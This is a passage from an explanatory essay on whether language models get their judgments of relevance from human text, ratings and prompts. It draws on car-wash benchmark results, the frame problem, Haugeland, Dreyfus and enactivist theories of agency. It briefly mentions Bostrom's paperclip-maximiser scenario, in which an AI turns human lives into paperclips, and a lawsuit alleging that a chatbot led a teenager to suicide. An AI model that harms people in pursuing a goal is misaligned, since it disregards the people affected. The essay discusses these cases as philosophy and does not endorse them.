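# Whether language models inherit their sense of relevance from human text and users

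## The problem of relevance and how a language model is trained

Large language models are computer programs trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. Given a question, a model usually responds to the facts that bear on the answer and leaves the others aside. But many philosophers hold that nothing matters to such a program, because it has no needs and neither gains nor loses by what it writes. The inheritance view is meant to explain how both could be true. It holds that models get their judgments of relevance from the people who wrote the training text, the people who rated the models' answers, and the users who type in what they want.

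Relevance here means the bearing that a fact, feature or action has on the task or situation at hand. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be at the car wash, and this fact settles the question even though the request doesn't mention it. The short distance is a distraction because it looks like a reason to walk. Almost everything else one could know about the scene has no bearing on the answer, including the car's colour, the name of the street, the day of the week and an indefinite number of other facts.

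The car-wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the man who posted it had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports similar replies from Gemini and DeepSeek and attributes them to "salience bias", the influence of the one number in the question. A controlled test, *The Model Says Walk* (2026), added two errands of the same kind (filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre) and put 18 prompts to each of seven models. GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of its 18 answers right, and the other six models together got 9 out of 108. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving on the car-wash question, while changes to the goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction.

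People make this mistake too. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test run by the software vendor Opper, also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them correctly chose to drive. That beat 48 of the 53 models, though it is lower than one might have guessed. These scores will become outdated because models change by the month, and the kind of mistake is more interesting than the rate.

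### The frame problem

Commentators on the Mastodon post soon raised the frame problem, which the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The term has a narrow and a broad sense.

The narrow problem belongs to logic. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) describes it as how to give rules for the effects of actions without having to state everything that the actions leave unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes had earlier wanted to prove, from a set of written facts, that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. They could not complete the proof until they added that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number.

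The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. Suppose a system has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Classical logic lets the system conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties this takes nearly M × N axioms, so even a small world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs close to 100,000 of them.

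Logicians wanted a single default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this because a new premise can only add conclusions, but the default must sometimes be withdrawn. For example, moving an object usually leaves its color unchanged, but not if someone moves it into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, and according to the Encyclopedia entry, the narrow problem is more or less solved.

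The broad problem is how a system finds what is relevant without examining everything. Not everyone likes calling this the frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, wrote that the philosophers' versions are only superficially related to the original. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for borrowing their term and gave the broad problem its best-known illustration, a story about three robots.

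The first robot, R1, has to fend for itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, registers that the battery is on a wagon, and calculates that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored that fact but had not inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery.

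Its designers build the next robot, R1D1, to deduce the side effects of a plan before acting on it, and set it in front of the same room. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is still proving that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels.

The designers then build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it puts each one on a list of things to ignore as soon as it finds it irrelevant. It has still not acted when the bomb goes off.

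R2D1 fails because it has to go through every fact to check which ones are relevant. Dennett concludes that an intelligent system has to ignore most of what it knows, and has to select the rest without an exhaustive search. More knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines R1D1 with a perfect probability for every effect of its action: 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the figure about the bomb among all the others. Fast look-up would not solve the problem either. A search engine, as the Encyclopedia entry points out, can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it is a mystery how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

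A solver needs some idea of what sort of question it is before deciding which facts to use. A simple rule, such as ignoring whatever the question leaves out, works only for some questions. It works for a puzzle Dennett takes from McCarthy, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge has misunderstood the exercise, since whoever sets such a puzzle expects the solver to ignore bridges that the text doesn't mention. The same rule gives the wrong answer to the car-wash question, because there the solver has to supply the missing fact.

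The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, divides the broad problem along roughly this line. His intra-context frame problem is to explain how a mechanism can act appropriately and fluidly within a given context. His inter-context frame problem is to explain how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can list them in advance, so that the mechanism must also recognise which context it is in. In the Encyclopedia entry's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, it is relevant that the cup can now be filled from the pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering is relevant instead. Adding rules for recognising contexts raises the question of how a system recognises when those rules apply, a regress that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made central to his critique of AI.

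Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models on something close to the intra-context problem. The prompt listed ten facts about a city, among them an old café, mimosa in bloom, delayed trains and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to identify which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. Oka then changed the situation so that the path near the café was closed and the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards, which made the café and the delays relevant. Several commercial models scored consistently well on a scale that Oka devised for the study. But the list made the task considerably easier, since no model had to come up with the candidate facts itself.

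The car-wash mistake looks more like a failure to recognise the context. *The Model Says Walk* used a control question about whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop, where distance is the right thing to consider. In both cases, the models' preference for walking fell along the same S-shaped curve as the distance grew. The need to bring the car lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, but no model's curve was flat, as it would have been if that need had settled the answer. The models treated the need for the car as a complication of a short trip, although the job can't be done without it.

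### How a model is made

Whatever sense of relevance a language model has comes from several stages of training and then from the prompt. Nobody writes frame axioms, or a list of what matters in which context, into the model. Companies seldom publish their full training methods, so the clearest account comes from an open project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

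The first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability p of the token that came next, which is equivalent to lowering −log p. Olmo 3 trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources such as web pages and academic papers. The writers of that text had chosen what was worth mentioning, so learning to predict it may mean learning their choices. Two shorter rounds followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, the other towards long documents.

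A model at this point can continue text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers train it further on example requests with good answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, other models wrote some of these examples, so people did not write all of its training material.

In preference training, human raters, or models used in their place, pick the better of two answers to a request. Training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other.

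Outcome training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses results that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem or a piece of code that must pass a test. *WildTrace* (2026), which puts Olmo 3 through the same sequence of later stages, uses a common version of the method. The model produces eight answers to one prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If two answers pass and get a reward of 1, while six fail and get 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and becomes more probable, while each failure is 0.25 below it and becomes less probable (some versions rescale these differences). If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. People choose the problems and decide what counts as passing, but nobody marks which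 steps of a solution were relevant.

For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its two follow-up rounds took about 47 days, and everything after that took about 9, including repeated trial runs. The length of a stage doesn't show how much it influences the model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training.

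The prompt comes last. It consists of the user's request and any instructions and background that a developer has added. It does not change the model's weights, but it specifies the task and can change which facts the answer depends on. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* took up the car-wash question after every stand-alone model its developers tried answered "walk", while their own interview-coaching system, to their surprise, answered "drive". That system adds to the question a role for the model to play, a scheme for reasoning, a profile of the user and retrieved background material.

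### Relevance where nothing is at stake

Relevance is a relation between a fact and a task. Something has significance for a person or animal when it matters to them because of their needs, concerns or commitments. A being's stakes are what it can gain or lose from what happens. In people the three usually occur together, so it is easy to assume that a system without stakes could not track relevance.

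A robot that Wheeler discusses shows that it could, at least in a small way. Barbara Webb modelled it on the female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer to a sound vibrates more strongly, so the cricket can reach the singer by moving towards that side. Two nerve cells link the ears to movement, and their activity fades at a rate that fits the rhythm of the right song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm doesn't set off the movement. No part of the mechanism goes through the sounds and sorts them into relevant and irrelevant, so R2D1's difficulty doesn't arise.

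The song has intrinsic significance for a living cricket because it matters to her own needs: her chance of mating depends on it. For Webb's robot, the song has at most derived significance, meaning that it matters only because it matters to somebody else, as a warning sign matters only because of the people who read it. If the robot goes the wrong way, Webb's experiment fails, but the robot is no worse off. The robot can still have competence, meaning reliable success at a task, whether or not it understands or feels anything.

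Wheeler instead takes the mechanism as a clue to how an agent can find itself in a meaningful context from the start, because the context is built into the way the mechanism works. He also regards the behaviour of real animals as plainly meaningful. That may be right about crickets, but the robot still has nothing to lose. The more serious limit of the example is that the robot deals with one signal in one context. Wheeler doubts that any collection of such special-purpose devices could cope with an open-ended range of contexts, and a language model has to deal with subjects as varied as recipes, contracts, grief and car washes. To explain how an agent could cope with such a range, Wheeler looks to networks whose parts continually change how one another work, though he grants that the evidence for them is far from decisive.

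### Three claims about borrowed significance

The idea that a model borrows its sense of what matters involves three claims, about where its judgments came from, how well they work, and where they fail. One can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the rest.

The origin claim is that models originally got their judgments of relevance from people who wrote text, rated outputs or used the models. Text written by other models does not refute this, since those models also learned from people, but it makes the inheritance less direct. A clearer counterexample would be a judgment of relevance that a model learned through outcome training and that did not come from anyone's text, rating or request.

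The sufficiency claim is that what models get from people is enough for competence at familiar kinds of tasks, without any needs or stakes of the model's own. This could be false even if the origin claim is true. People rarely bother to write down that one must take the car to the car wash, so a model's judgments could come from human text even though that text is a poor source of such facts. The sufficiency claim could also be true while the origin claim is false, if human material would have been enough but some models got part of their sense of relevance elsewhere.

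According to the boundary claim, borrowed relevance fails where there is no precedent, meaning no case in the human record similar enough to the present one to show what matters in it. Someone can accept the other two claims and reject this one if they think that what a model learns from old cases carries over to new ones. The car-wash results provide little evidence for or against the boundary claim, because people have been driving to car washes for generations and there is plenty of precedent. The models that said "walk" are a problem for the sufficiency claim. A test of the boundary claim needs a task with no close match in the record, and a way to tell a good answer from a bad one without an earlier case for comparison.

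## The view that computers do not care

If nothing matters to a language model, that might limit what it can do, or at least what it can understand. The philosophers John Haugeland and Hubert Dreyfus made similar arguments about computers decades before language models existed. Both drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people first encounter the things around them as useful, broken, missing or in the way, and only later, if at all, as objects with neutral properties.

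Near the start of his essay *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", and he gives his reasons in the rest of the essay. He was writing about programs that worked by logic and stored rules. In *Haugeland’s understanding*, Lemelin (2025) examines whether those reasons still hold for language models.

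### Haugeland's four holisms

Haugeland begins with the uncontroversial point that a reader has to place a piece of text in some larger whole to make sense of it. He distinguishes four kinds of holism by what that whole is.

Holism of intentional interpretation concerns patterns of behaviour, and his example is chess. Suppose someone claims that a strange device is playing chess. To support the claim, they have to say what counts as the device's inputs and outputs, provide a manual for translating the outputs into moves, and let a sceptic play against it. The sceptic can't judge any output alone, because it counts as a certain queen move only if earlier outputs counted as certain knight or bishop moves. Together, the moves have to make a legal and reasonably sensible game. The pieces can be bottle caps, as long as everyone follows the rules. An ordinary chess program easily meets this standard.

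Common-sense holism concerns background knowledge. In Haugeland's example "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," "it" could grammatically refer to the bathtub. Readers take it to mean the raincoat because they know what people do with wet coats, and most never notice the ambiguity. Another of his examples mentions a toreador whose pants "seemed painted on", which readers know not to take literally. Haugeland calls this a real-time holism because the next sentence might depend on any part of what a reader knows.

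In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he called the same difficulty the problem of relevance and explained it with an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into another language. "Pen" can mean a playpen or a fountain pen, and few other languages have one word for both. To choose the right word, a translator has to consider how big boxes and pens usually are, which the sentence doesn't mention.

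Situation holism applies when a reader must understand the situation before they can interpret a sentence. Haugeland's example is the mystery novel, whose author scatters the important clues and makes them ambiguous. A mention of muddy boots may just set the scene, or it may identify the murderer. The reader can only tell by trying out different versions of the plot, and the same words mean something different in each.

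A machine might manage all of this by having enough knowledge and using it well. Existential holism is different because the whole is the reader's own life. Take the sentence "I couldn't look my brother in the eye after that" (the example is not Haugeland's). The speaker did something that he thinks a decent brother would not have done, and it has damaged his idea of who he is. Haugeland holds that guilt, folly, self-respect and achievement can matter only to a being that "cares about who it is, as some sort of enduring whole". "Enduring" matters because a being with no sense of itself over time would have no reason to be ashamed today of what it did last week, and no image of itself to protect, so it could not find in the sentence what a human reader finds there. Haugeland concludes that only a being that cares about itself in this way can read.

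Haugeland adds that a person's concern with who they are is at least one thing that plausibly matters for its own sake. He argues that machines have no personality, so they can't have this concern and nothing can really matter to them. Things would then have no intrinsic significance for a machine, even if they mattered to its users. He qualifies this with the words "at present", so the argument does not rule out a future machine that has a personality.

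Haugeland sees no difference in kind between appreciating literature and understanding everyday talk, so on his view this applies to talk about car washes as well as to novels and confessions. He exempts only a few narrow activities, such as playing chess, analysing mass spectra and booking flights.

The inference from what a text is about to what its reader must be like seems the step most open to doubt. People follow stories about feelings they have never had. Haugeland could answer that they extend what they know from their own lives, and that a machine has no life to draw on. That is probably how people read, but it does not show that this is the only way to understand a story, and it leaves open what a reader without a life would get wrong.

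### Understanding and competence

Haugeland's line can therefore mean two things. The first, which might be called the understanding thesis, is that a system that does not care does not understand, however good its answers are. The second, the competence thesis, is that such a system will not reliably give good answers, at least where it has to judge what is relevant.

People who accept one of these theses often talk as if they had also shown the other, but the two theses conflict with different parts of the inheritance view. The competence thesis contradicts the sufficiency claim, that what models get from people is enough for familiar tasks. The understanding thesis is compatible with that claim, because a model could owe all its success to human text and work very well without understanding anything.

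Haugeland's essay supports the understanding thesis, since its conclusion is about who can read. It is less clear what the essay implies about competence. Programs handled ordinary language badly when he wrote it, so there was little reason to ask what to say about a machine that passed every test and still did not care.

### Dreyfus's argument about relevance

Dreyfus was more concerned with what machines would fail to do, and argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a program that works by rules can't even recognise what situation it is in. Wheeler quotes his main illustration, in which a program has to pick out two dots in a picture as eyes. To do this, it must already have recognised a face, which requires separating relevant features, such as hair, from shadows and highlights. It can separate them only if it has already recognised the scene as, say, a domestic one, where one expects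 faces. But recognising a domestic scene requires attending to the people and ignoring the clouds, which depends on a wider context, and so on without end.

In Dreyfus's view, people escape the regress because they are never outside all contexts, waiting to find out which one applies. Their bodies, skills and needs already involve them in what is going on. Wheeler gives the example of a driver with a puncture. She was on her way somewhere and the tyre has stopped her, so she sees it as a problem without first registering a lump of rubber with a certain mass and inferring that it is one. In a passage that Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes, Dreyfus said that the meaningful things people deal with are "the world itself", not a model in their heads.

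Twenty years later, Dreyfus (1992) reissued the book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction. Much of the introduction is about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his team were writing down the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. This included the facts that George Bush wears underwear and that when he is in Washington, his left foot is there too.

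Dreyfus worried less about storing facts like these than about how a computer would find the few it needed when somebody said something in a particular situation. It would have to classify the situation, search its facts for any that could be relevant in situations of that type, and then deduce which of them were relevant in this one. Every added fact makes the search longer, whereas the more people know about a person or a situation, the more easily other relevant knowledge comes to mind. Lenat wanted to solve the problem by adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that this would only add more facts to search through and might make the problem worse.

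Hubert Dreyfus attributes the human advantage to skill, an explanation he took from his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as which side has more pieces. A competent player sets a goal and looks at the position for whatever bears on it. To a player with much more experience, the relevant aspects stand out without a search, and to a grandmaster the right move usually just occurs. On this account, some features stand out because the player wants something from the position and has met many positions like it, not because the player selects them from a complete list.

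Dreyfus thought that having a body also helps people understand language. Lenat had collected sentences that are hard for computers, including "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" means the dog, but if the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", the word would mean the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining what they would feel and do in Mary's place, with a pane of glass in the way, rather than by looking up facts about dogs and windows.

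The most awkward case for Dreyfus was Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common-sense knowledge from books that people read to her. Dreyfus's opponents took this as evidence that intelligence does not need a body. He answered that Madeleine did have a body. She could feel, both physically and emotionally, and she was an expert at talking with people, so she could imagine herself in the situations she heard about. Bodily skills and imagination might therefore be necessary for getting common sense even from books.

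This answer is fair, but it shows only that Madeleine's case does not decide the matter. A language model is closer to the case Dreyfus's opponents needed, since it learns from text and has no body. Whether models have refuted him is a separate question, partly because his main target was stored facts and rules.

Dreyfus also argued that a database without the practice of gift-giving could not make sense of an innovation in it. In the society that the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu described, returning an identical object at once amounts to refusing the gift, so one has to wait and give something different. People who grew up there need no rule for how long to wait. Someone who has mastered the practice can sometimes even give a kind of gift that had never counted as appropriate, and others will see afterwards that it was exactly right. Dreyfus's argument resembles the boundary claim, that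 borrowed relevance fails where there is no precedent. But the new gift has some precedent, since people can recognise it as right only because they already know what gifts are for.

### What Dreyfus thought a network would need

Dreyfus was friendlier to neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. Designers train a network on examples of situations paired with responses, rather than giving it rules for relating the features of a situation, and hope that it will respond appropriately to new situations. This gave him a plausible account of how skill could work without rules, but he doubted that a network would respond to new situations in the ways people find appropriate.

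He illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army network that learned to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the forest alone. It did well until the researchers tried it on new photographs. They then found that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had apparently learned to detect shadows. Shadows separated the two sets of training pictures as well as tanks did, so this was the wrong lesson only because the army cared about tanks.

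Dreyfus concluded from this that a network that generalises as people do would have to respond to a situation in terms of the features that are relevant to human beings. Those features would have to reflect what past experience had shown to be important, as well as the recent experiences that give someone a perspective on the present situation. Only then would the network have human-like expectations and be able to notice when something unexpected was present or something expected was missing. No network of the time could do this. At the end of the introduction he put the requirement more broadly, saying that a learning device would have to share enough human concerns and structure to learn to generalise as human beings do. He thought it unlikely that anyone could build such a device.

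Whether a network shares human concerns depends a good deal on what "share" means. In a weak sense, a network shares them if its responses follow what matters to people, whether or not anything matters to the network. On the inheritance view, human text and human ratings can make a model share human concerns in this sense. In a strong sense, a network shares them only if it has concerns of its own that are like ours. The tank story supports requiring only the weak sense, because the network would have been fine if it had picked out tanks for any reason. Dreyfus's remarks about Mary and Madeleine point towards requiring the strong sense.

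By 2007, Dreyfus was asking for something close to the strong requirement. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007), he criticised researchers who had followed Heidegger in rejecting internal models of the world and had built systems meant to deal with their surroundings directly. He thought these systems still did not respond to significance as it changes with the situation. To respond to what is significant for human beings in particular, he argued, a system would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought this was far beyond what researchers could then do.

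Dreyfus is the main source for the competence thesis, though he held it with some caution. In 1992 he wrote that nobody had proved it impossible to produce general intelligence from facts and rules, but that there was no reason to think the attempt could succeed. His claim about networks is also a forecast, based on an argument about how people generalise. A machine that lacked human needs but still generalised as people do would count against that claim, which makes it easier to refute than Haugeland's claim about who can read.

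### Additive and transformative accounts of understanding

Lemelin applies Haugeland's view to machines that produce the right answers. Given the raincoat sentence, ChatGPT replied that the coat was wet and explained that the other reading would make the sentence confusing. Lemelin grants that today's models seem to meet the conditions for the first three holisms. He also sees no sign of a limit in principle on what they can produce, but he denies that they understand any of it.

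His case depends on a contrast between additive and transformative accounts, which he adapts from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an additive account, understanding is a sum of separable parts. Someone who expects a model to achieve understanding through more parameters, training data or modules holds an additive account. So does a critic who thinks that models have the same underlying machinery as people and lack only one ingredient, such as a sense of self. Haugeland's essay is easy to read as additive, because it moves from one holism to the next as if each were another test to pass, with caring as the last.

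On a transformative account, caring changes what the other abilities are. Boyle argued that being rational makes human perception a different capacity from the start, rather than ordinary animal perception with reason added on top. Lemelin makes the corresponding claim about language. In his view, a person reading and a model processing text exercise different capacities even when they give the same answer. His opponents might compare reading to flight, since a bird and an aeroplane both fly although only the bird flaps its wings, but Lemelin thinks the comparison fails.

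To explain why caring matters so much, he reads the three earlier holisms through Heidegger's account of time. Fixed rules, as in chess, belong to the present. Common sense is inherited from the past, and following a plot means anticipating the future. In a human life the three are inseparable, because people always deal with what is in front of them from a history they did not choose and for the sake of what they might become. Heidegger called this structure care. If Lemelin is right, one can't build the three abilities separately and add caring afterwards, because without caring they are not the human abilities.

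Lemelin thinks caring also requires the capacity to take responsibility. His example is a biologist who studies cell division. She has to observe carefully and keep to the standards of her field, but she must also be ready to find that the field's whole framework is wrong. If it is, she may have to give it up, along with her idea of herself as a biologist. He thinks only a being that can put itself at stake like this has objects to get right or wrong. A language model has no self-understanding to lose, so in his view it has no world for its words to be about.

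This protects the understanding thesis from any benchmark. But if models can produce whatever people can, no test of answers will separate the two capacities, so the thesis depends entirely on the philosophical argument, which has gaps. Lemelin says he mentions Boyle only to adapt his terms, and he looks to Haugeland's later essays for a defence of the claim that matters most. A critic who thinks that understanding is simply the ability to use words well in new situations would find little here to change their mind.

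Lemelin points to behaviour once. He says that because models do not care, they are indifferent to the stakes of what they write, sometimes with gruesome results, and he cites a lawsuit in which a mother says that a chatbot led her son to kill himself. But a system that misses what matters in a conversation with someone in danger lacks competence at that task, which the understanding thesis does not predict. Lemelin would need the competence thesis, which he has otherwise given up. The lawsuit's allegations are thin evidence for that thesis, and they can't show whether the cause was a lack of caring or poor training.

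### Winograd on care

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks in response to English-like commands. Dreyfus lists it among the successes that made AI look so promising by the late 1960s. Winograd later turned against the assumptions behind such work, and in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores challenged the idea that intelligence consists of formal operations on explicit representations. Rousse (2025) explains in *Care at the Edge of Automation* that they also rejected the idea that communication is the transmission of information. A driver who promises to pick someone up is committing to do it as well as stating what will happen.

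In *What's up with AI*, a talk at the Topos Institute in October 2025, Winograd (2025) listed ten possible differences between humans and computers, including consciousness, understanding, belief, desire and autonomy. He then showed the list again with the word "Care" beside it. On a later slide, he called care the underlying foundation of what it means to be human.

This sounds like Haugeland, but Winograd's slides don't argue for the competence thesis. He worries about what AI does to people, and several of his worries arise because the machines work well enough. They include convincing fake video that makes people stop believing anything, and a cuddly chatbot toy that told a four-year-old it loved her. The slides also don't argue that caring is necessary for understanding. They present care mainly as something people may lose touch with when they treat their lives as a series of problems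 to optimise.

Winograd warns against trying to give a machine a sense of what matters by writing down what matters once and for all and then optimising for it. He calls it naive to assume that there are general human values that people can articulate. This is close to Dreyfus's complaint about Cyc. The objection has less force against the inheritance view, which holds that models pick up what matters from countless particular things that people wrote rather than from a list of values.

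Rousse, who works in the same tradition, uses an example from Nick Bostrom that separates competence from care. Bostrom imagines a machine designed only to make paperclips as efficiently as possible. It becomes enormously intelligent and turns the planet's resources, including human lives, into paperclips, without ever considering why paperclips matter or for whose sake anyone should make them. Rousse takes it as a picture of efficiency without care. But to carry out its plan, the machine would have to be extremely good at finding whatever is relevant to making paperclips. Anyone who thinks such a machine is possible has therefore already given up the competence thesis, at least for tasks whose goal somebody else has supplied. The remaining question is which goals are worth having, and Rousse thinks people can take up that question only because they care. He adds that people probably care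 because they are fragile, mortal and dependent on one another.

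## The view that relevance needs a living body with something to lose

If people care because they are fragile and mortal, as Rousse suggests, other living things may have the beginnings of care too. Enactivists, who study the mind as an activity of living bodies in their surroundings, go further and hold that nothing would be relevant to anything without organisms that could die. On their view, a bacterium already has something that computers lack, even though it has no sense of who it is and can't feel shame.

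### From staying alive to finding things relevant

In *Patterns of Life*, the biologist Francisco Varela (1997) starts from the cell, which takes in molecules and makes its own parts from them, including the enzymes that drive its chemistry and the membrane that holds it together. These parts keep the production going. Varela and Humberto Maturana named this process autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. The cell has to keep replacing its parts as they decay, and a disturbance it can't cope with destroys it. Enactivists use "precariousness" for this dependence on an activity that can fail.

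Once something can fail in this way, its surroundings can be good or bad for it. For example, when a bacterium swims towards more concentrated sugar, the sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to stay alive. A scientist could describe the swimming in terms of the permeability of the membrane, the thickness of the fluid and the beating of the flagella, the threads that drive the bacterium along, but nothing in that description would make the sugar food.

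Varela therefore distinguishes an organism's environment, as an outside observer would describe it, from its world, which is the environment as it bears on that organism. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of water, which makes a different world for a paramecium than for a porpoise. The single-celled paramecium has to drill its way through water as if it were syrup, while the porpoise hardly notices that water is sticky. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the organism's part in creating its world. The organism responds to things according to how they affect its survival, which makes some of them relevant and leaves the rest as mere chemistry.

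Self-production alone doesn't explain why the bacterium swims. Thompson (2011) points out that a system which only makes and repairs its own boundary has no metabolism and can't adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. But bacteria register how quickly the concentration of a chemical changes as they swim, and they change direction accordingly. More sugar is better for them than less, so they need a way to respond to better and worse conditions as well as a way to stay intact.

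It is less clear whether the bacterium has a purpose in doing this. Varela wrote that a cell acts on what is missing "so that" it can continue, but he added that the phrase implied no purpose, only the circular logic of self-production. He and Andreas Weber later argued that self-producing systems do have purposes of their own. In an extended abstract on enactive theories of value, Barrett asks whether this brings real purpose back into biology or only gives a more sophisticated explanation of why organisms seem to have it. The inheritance view doesn't depend on the answer, because a bacterium can starve and so has something at stake even if it has no purpose.

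### Small worlds and large worlds

A year before the joint paper, Jaeger (2023) used this biology in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* to argue that no program of the present kind could be a real agent or have general intelligence. He relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds.

In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible steps between them. Jaeger holds that an algorithm always operates in a small world, which consists of its code, its formatted data, the machine it runs on and a target somebody has set. More data makes this world bigger but does not make it large in Savage's sense. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Most problems there don't come with a definition, so the organism has to form them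 from what is going on around it before it can solve them.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors in 2024, uses the term "relevance realization" for this process of turning an ill-defined situation into a problem definite enough to work on. Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why no algorithm can do all of it. Nobody can list in advance the features of a large world that might turn out to be relevant. Relevant features also have no common property that a program could look for, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Rules of thumb help people ignore most of what they could consider, but choosing a rule or deciding where to search already requires some idea of what is relevant, which leads to a regress like the one Dreyfus described.

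Jaeger and colleagues add an account of how organisms escape the regress. What is relevant to an organism depends on its goals, which ultimately come from having to stay alive. An algorithm wants nothing, so it never faces the problem. Jaeger says in the same passage that the problem is intractable for AI and that it does not exist for an algorithm. These seemingly contradictory claims can both be true if the people who decide what to put into the program are the ones who face the problem.

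The bacterium fits this account less well than Jaeger thinks. He says that even the simplest organism can deal with the problem of relevance, because a bacterium has evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins. But the bacterium doesn't turn a large world into a problem. Natural selection gave it receptors for certain chemicals, and it would presumably also swim towards something useless that fit the same receptors. It looks more like Webb's robot cricket than like a person working out whether to walk to the car wash. If selection can make an organism sensitive to what is relevant without any search through the alternatives, it takes a further argument to show that training could not do this for a model.

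Jaeger also argues that a model's goals always come from outside. He is right that people decide what a model trains on and what counts as success. But this shows only whose goals the model serves, not how well it serves them.

The claim that no algorithm can completely capture relevance realization is also weaker than it sounds, because no organism notices everything relevant either. Jaeger and colleagues call their argument an incompleteness argument, and they allow that a program could superficially imitate the process. Experiments would have to show how far the imitation could go.

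Jaeger makes testable predictions. He expects algorithms to beat people at well-defined tasks such as go, long mathematical proofs and filling in blanks in a text, but not to compete with them at common sense, handling ambiguity or solving ill-defined problems. In his view, a purely formal system leaves no room for double meanings. Yet *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which shares much of his theoretical background, reports that language models have passed several tests of common sense, including some that researchers designed to be hard for them. The models can also explain jokes, though with notable limitations.

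Jaeger could reply that a test question belongs to a small world because somebody has already written it down. By that standard, nearly every request one person makes of another would too. Although the car-wash question consists of a few dozen well-defined symbols, its text does not list the facts that bear on it.

### Which conditions for agency a model fails

In a 2025 journal paper, Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a language model is an agent, a system that acts by itself according to its own goals or norms. They use three conditions from earlier work by Barandiaran and others: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. The bacterium on the sugar gradient meets all three. It has individuality because it produces itself and its boundary. It has normativity because what it needs to survive makes some chemicals good for it and others bad. It has interactional asymmetry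 because it changes its own relation to its surroundings by swimming, and so is the source of what happens between them.

They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people and other machines produce it and keep it running. It is also unclear whether the model is the text going through it, the set of operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

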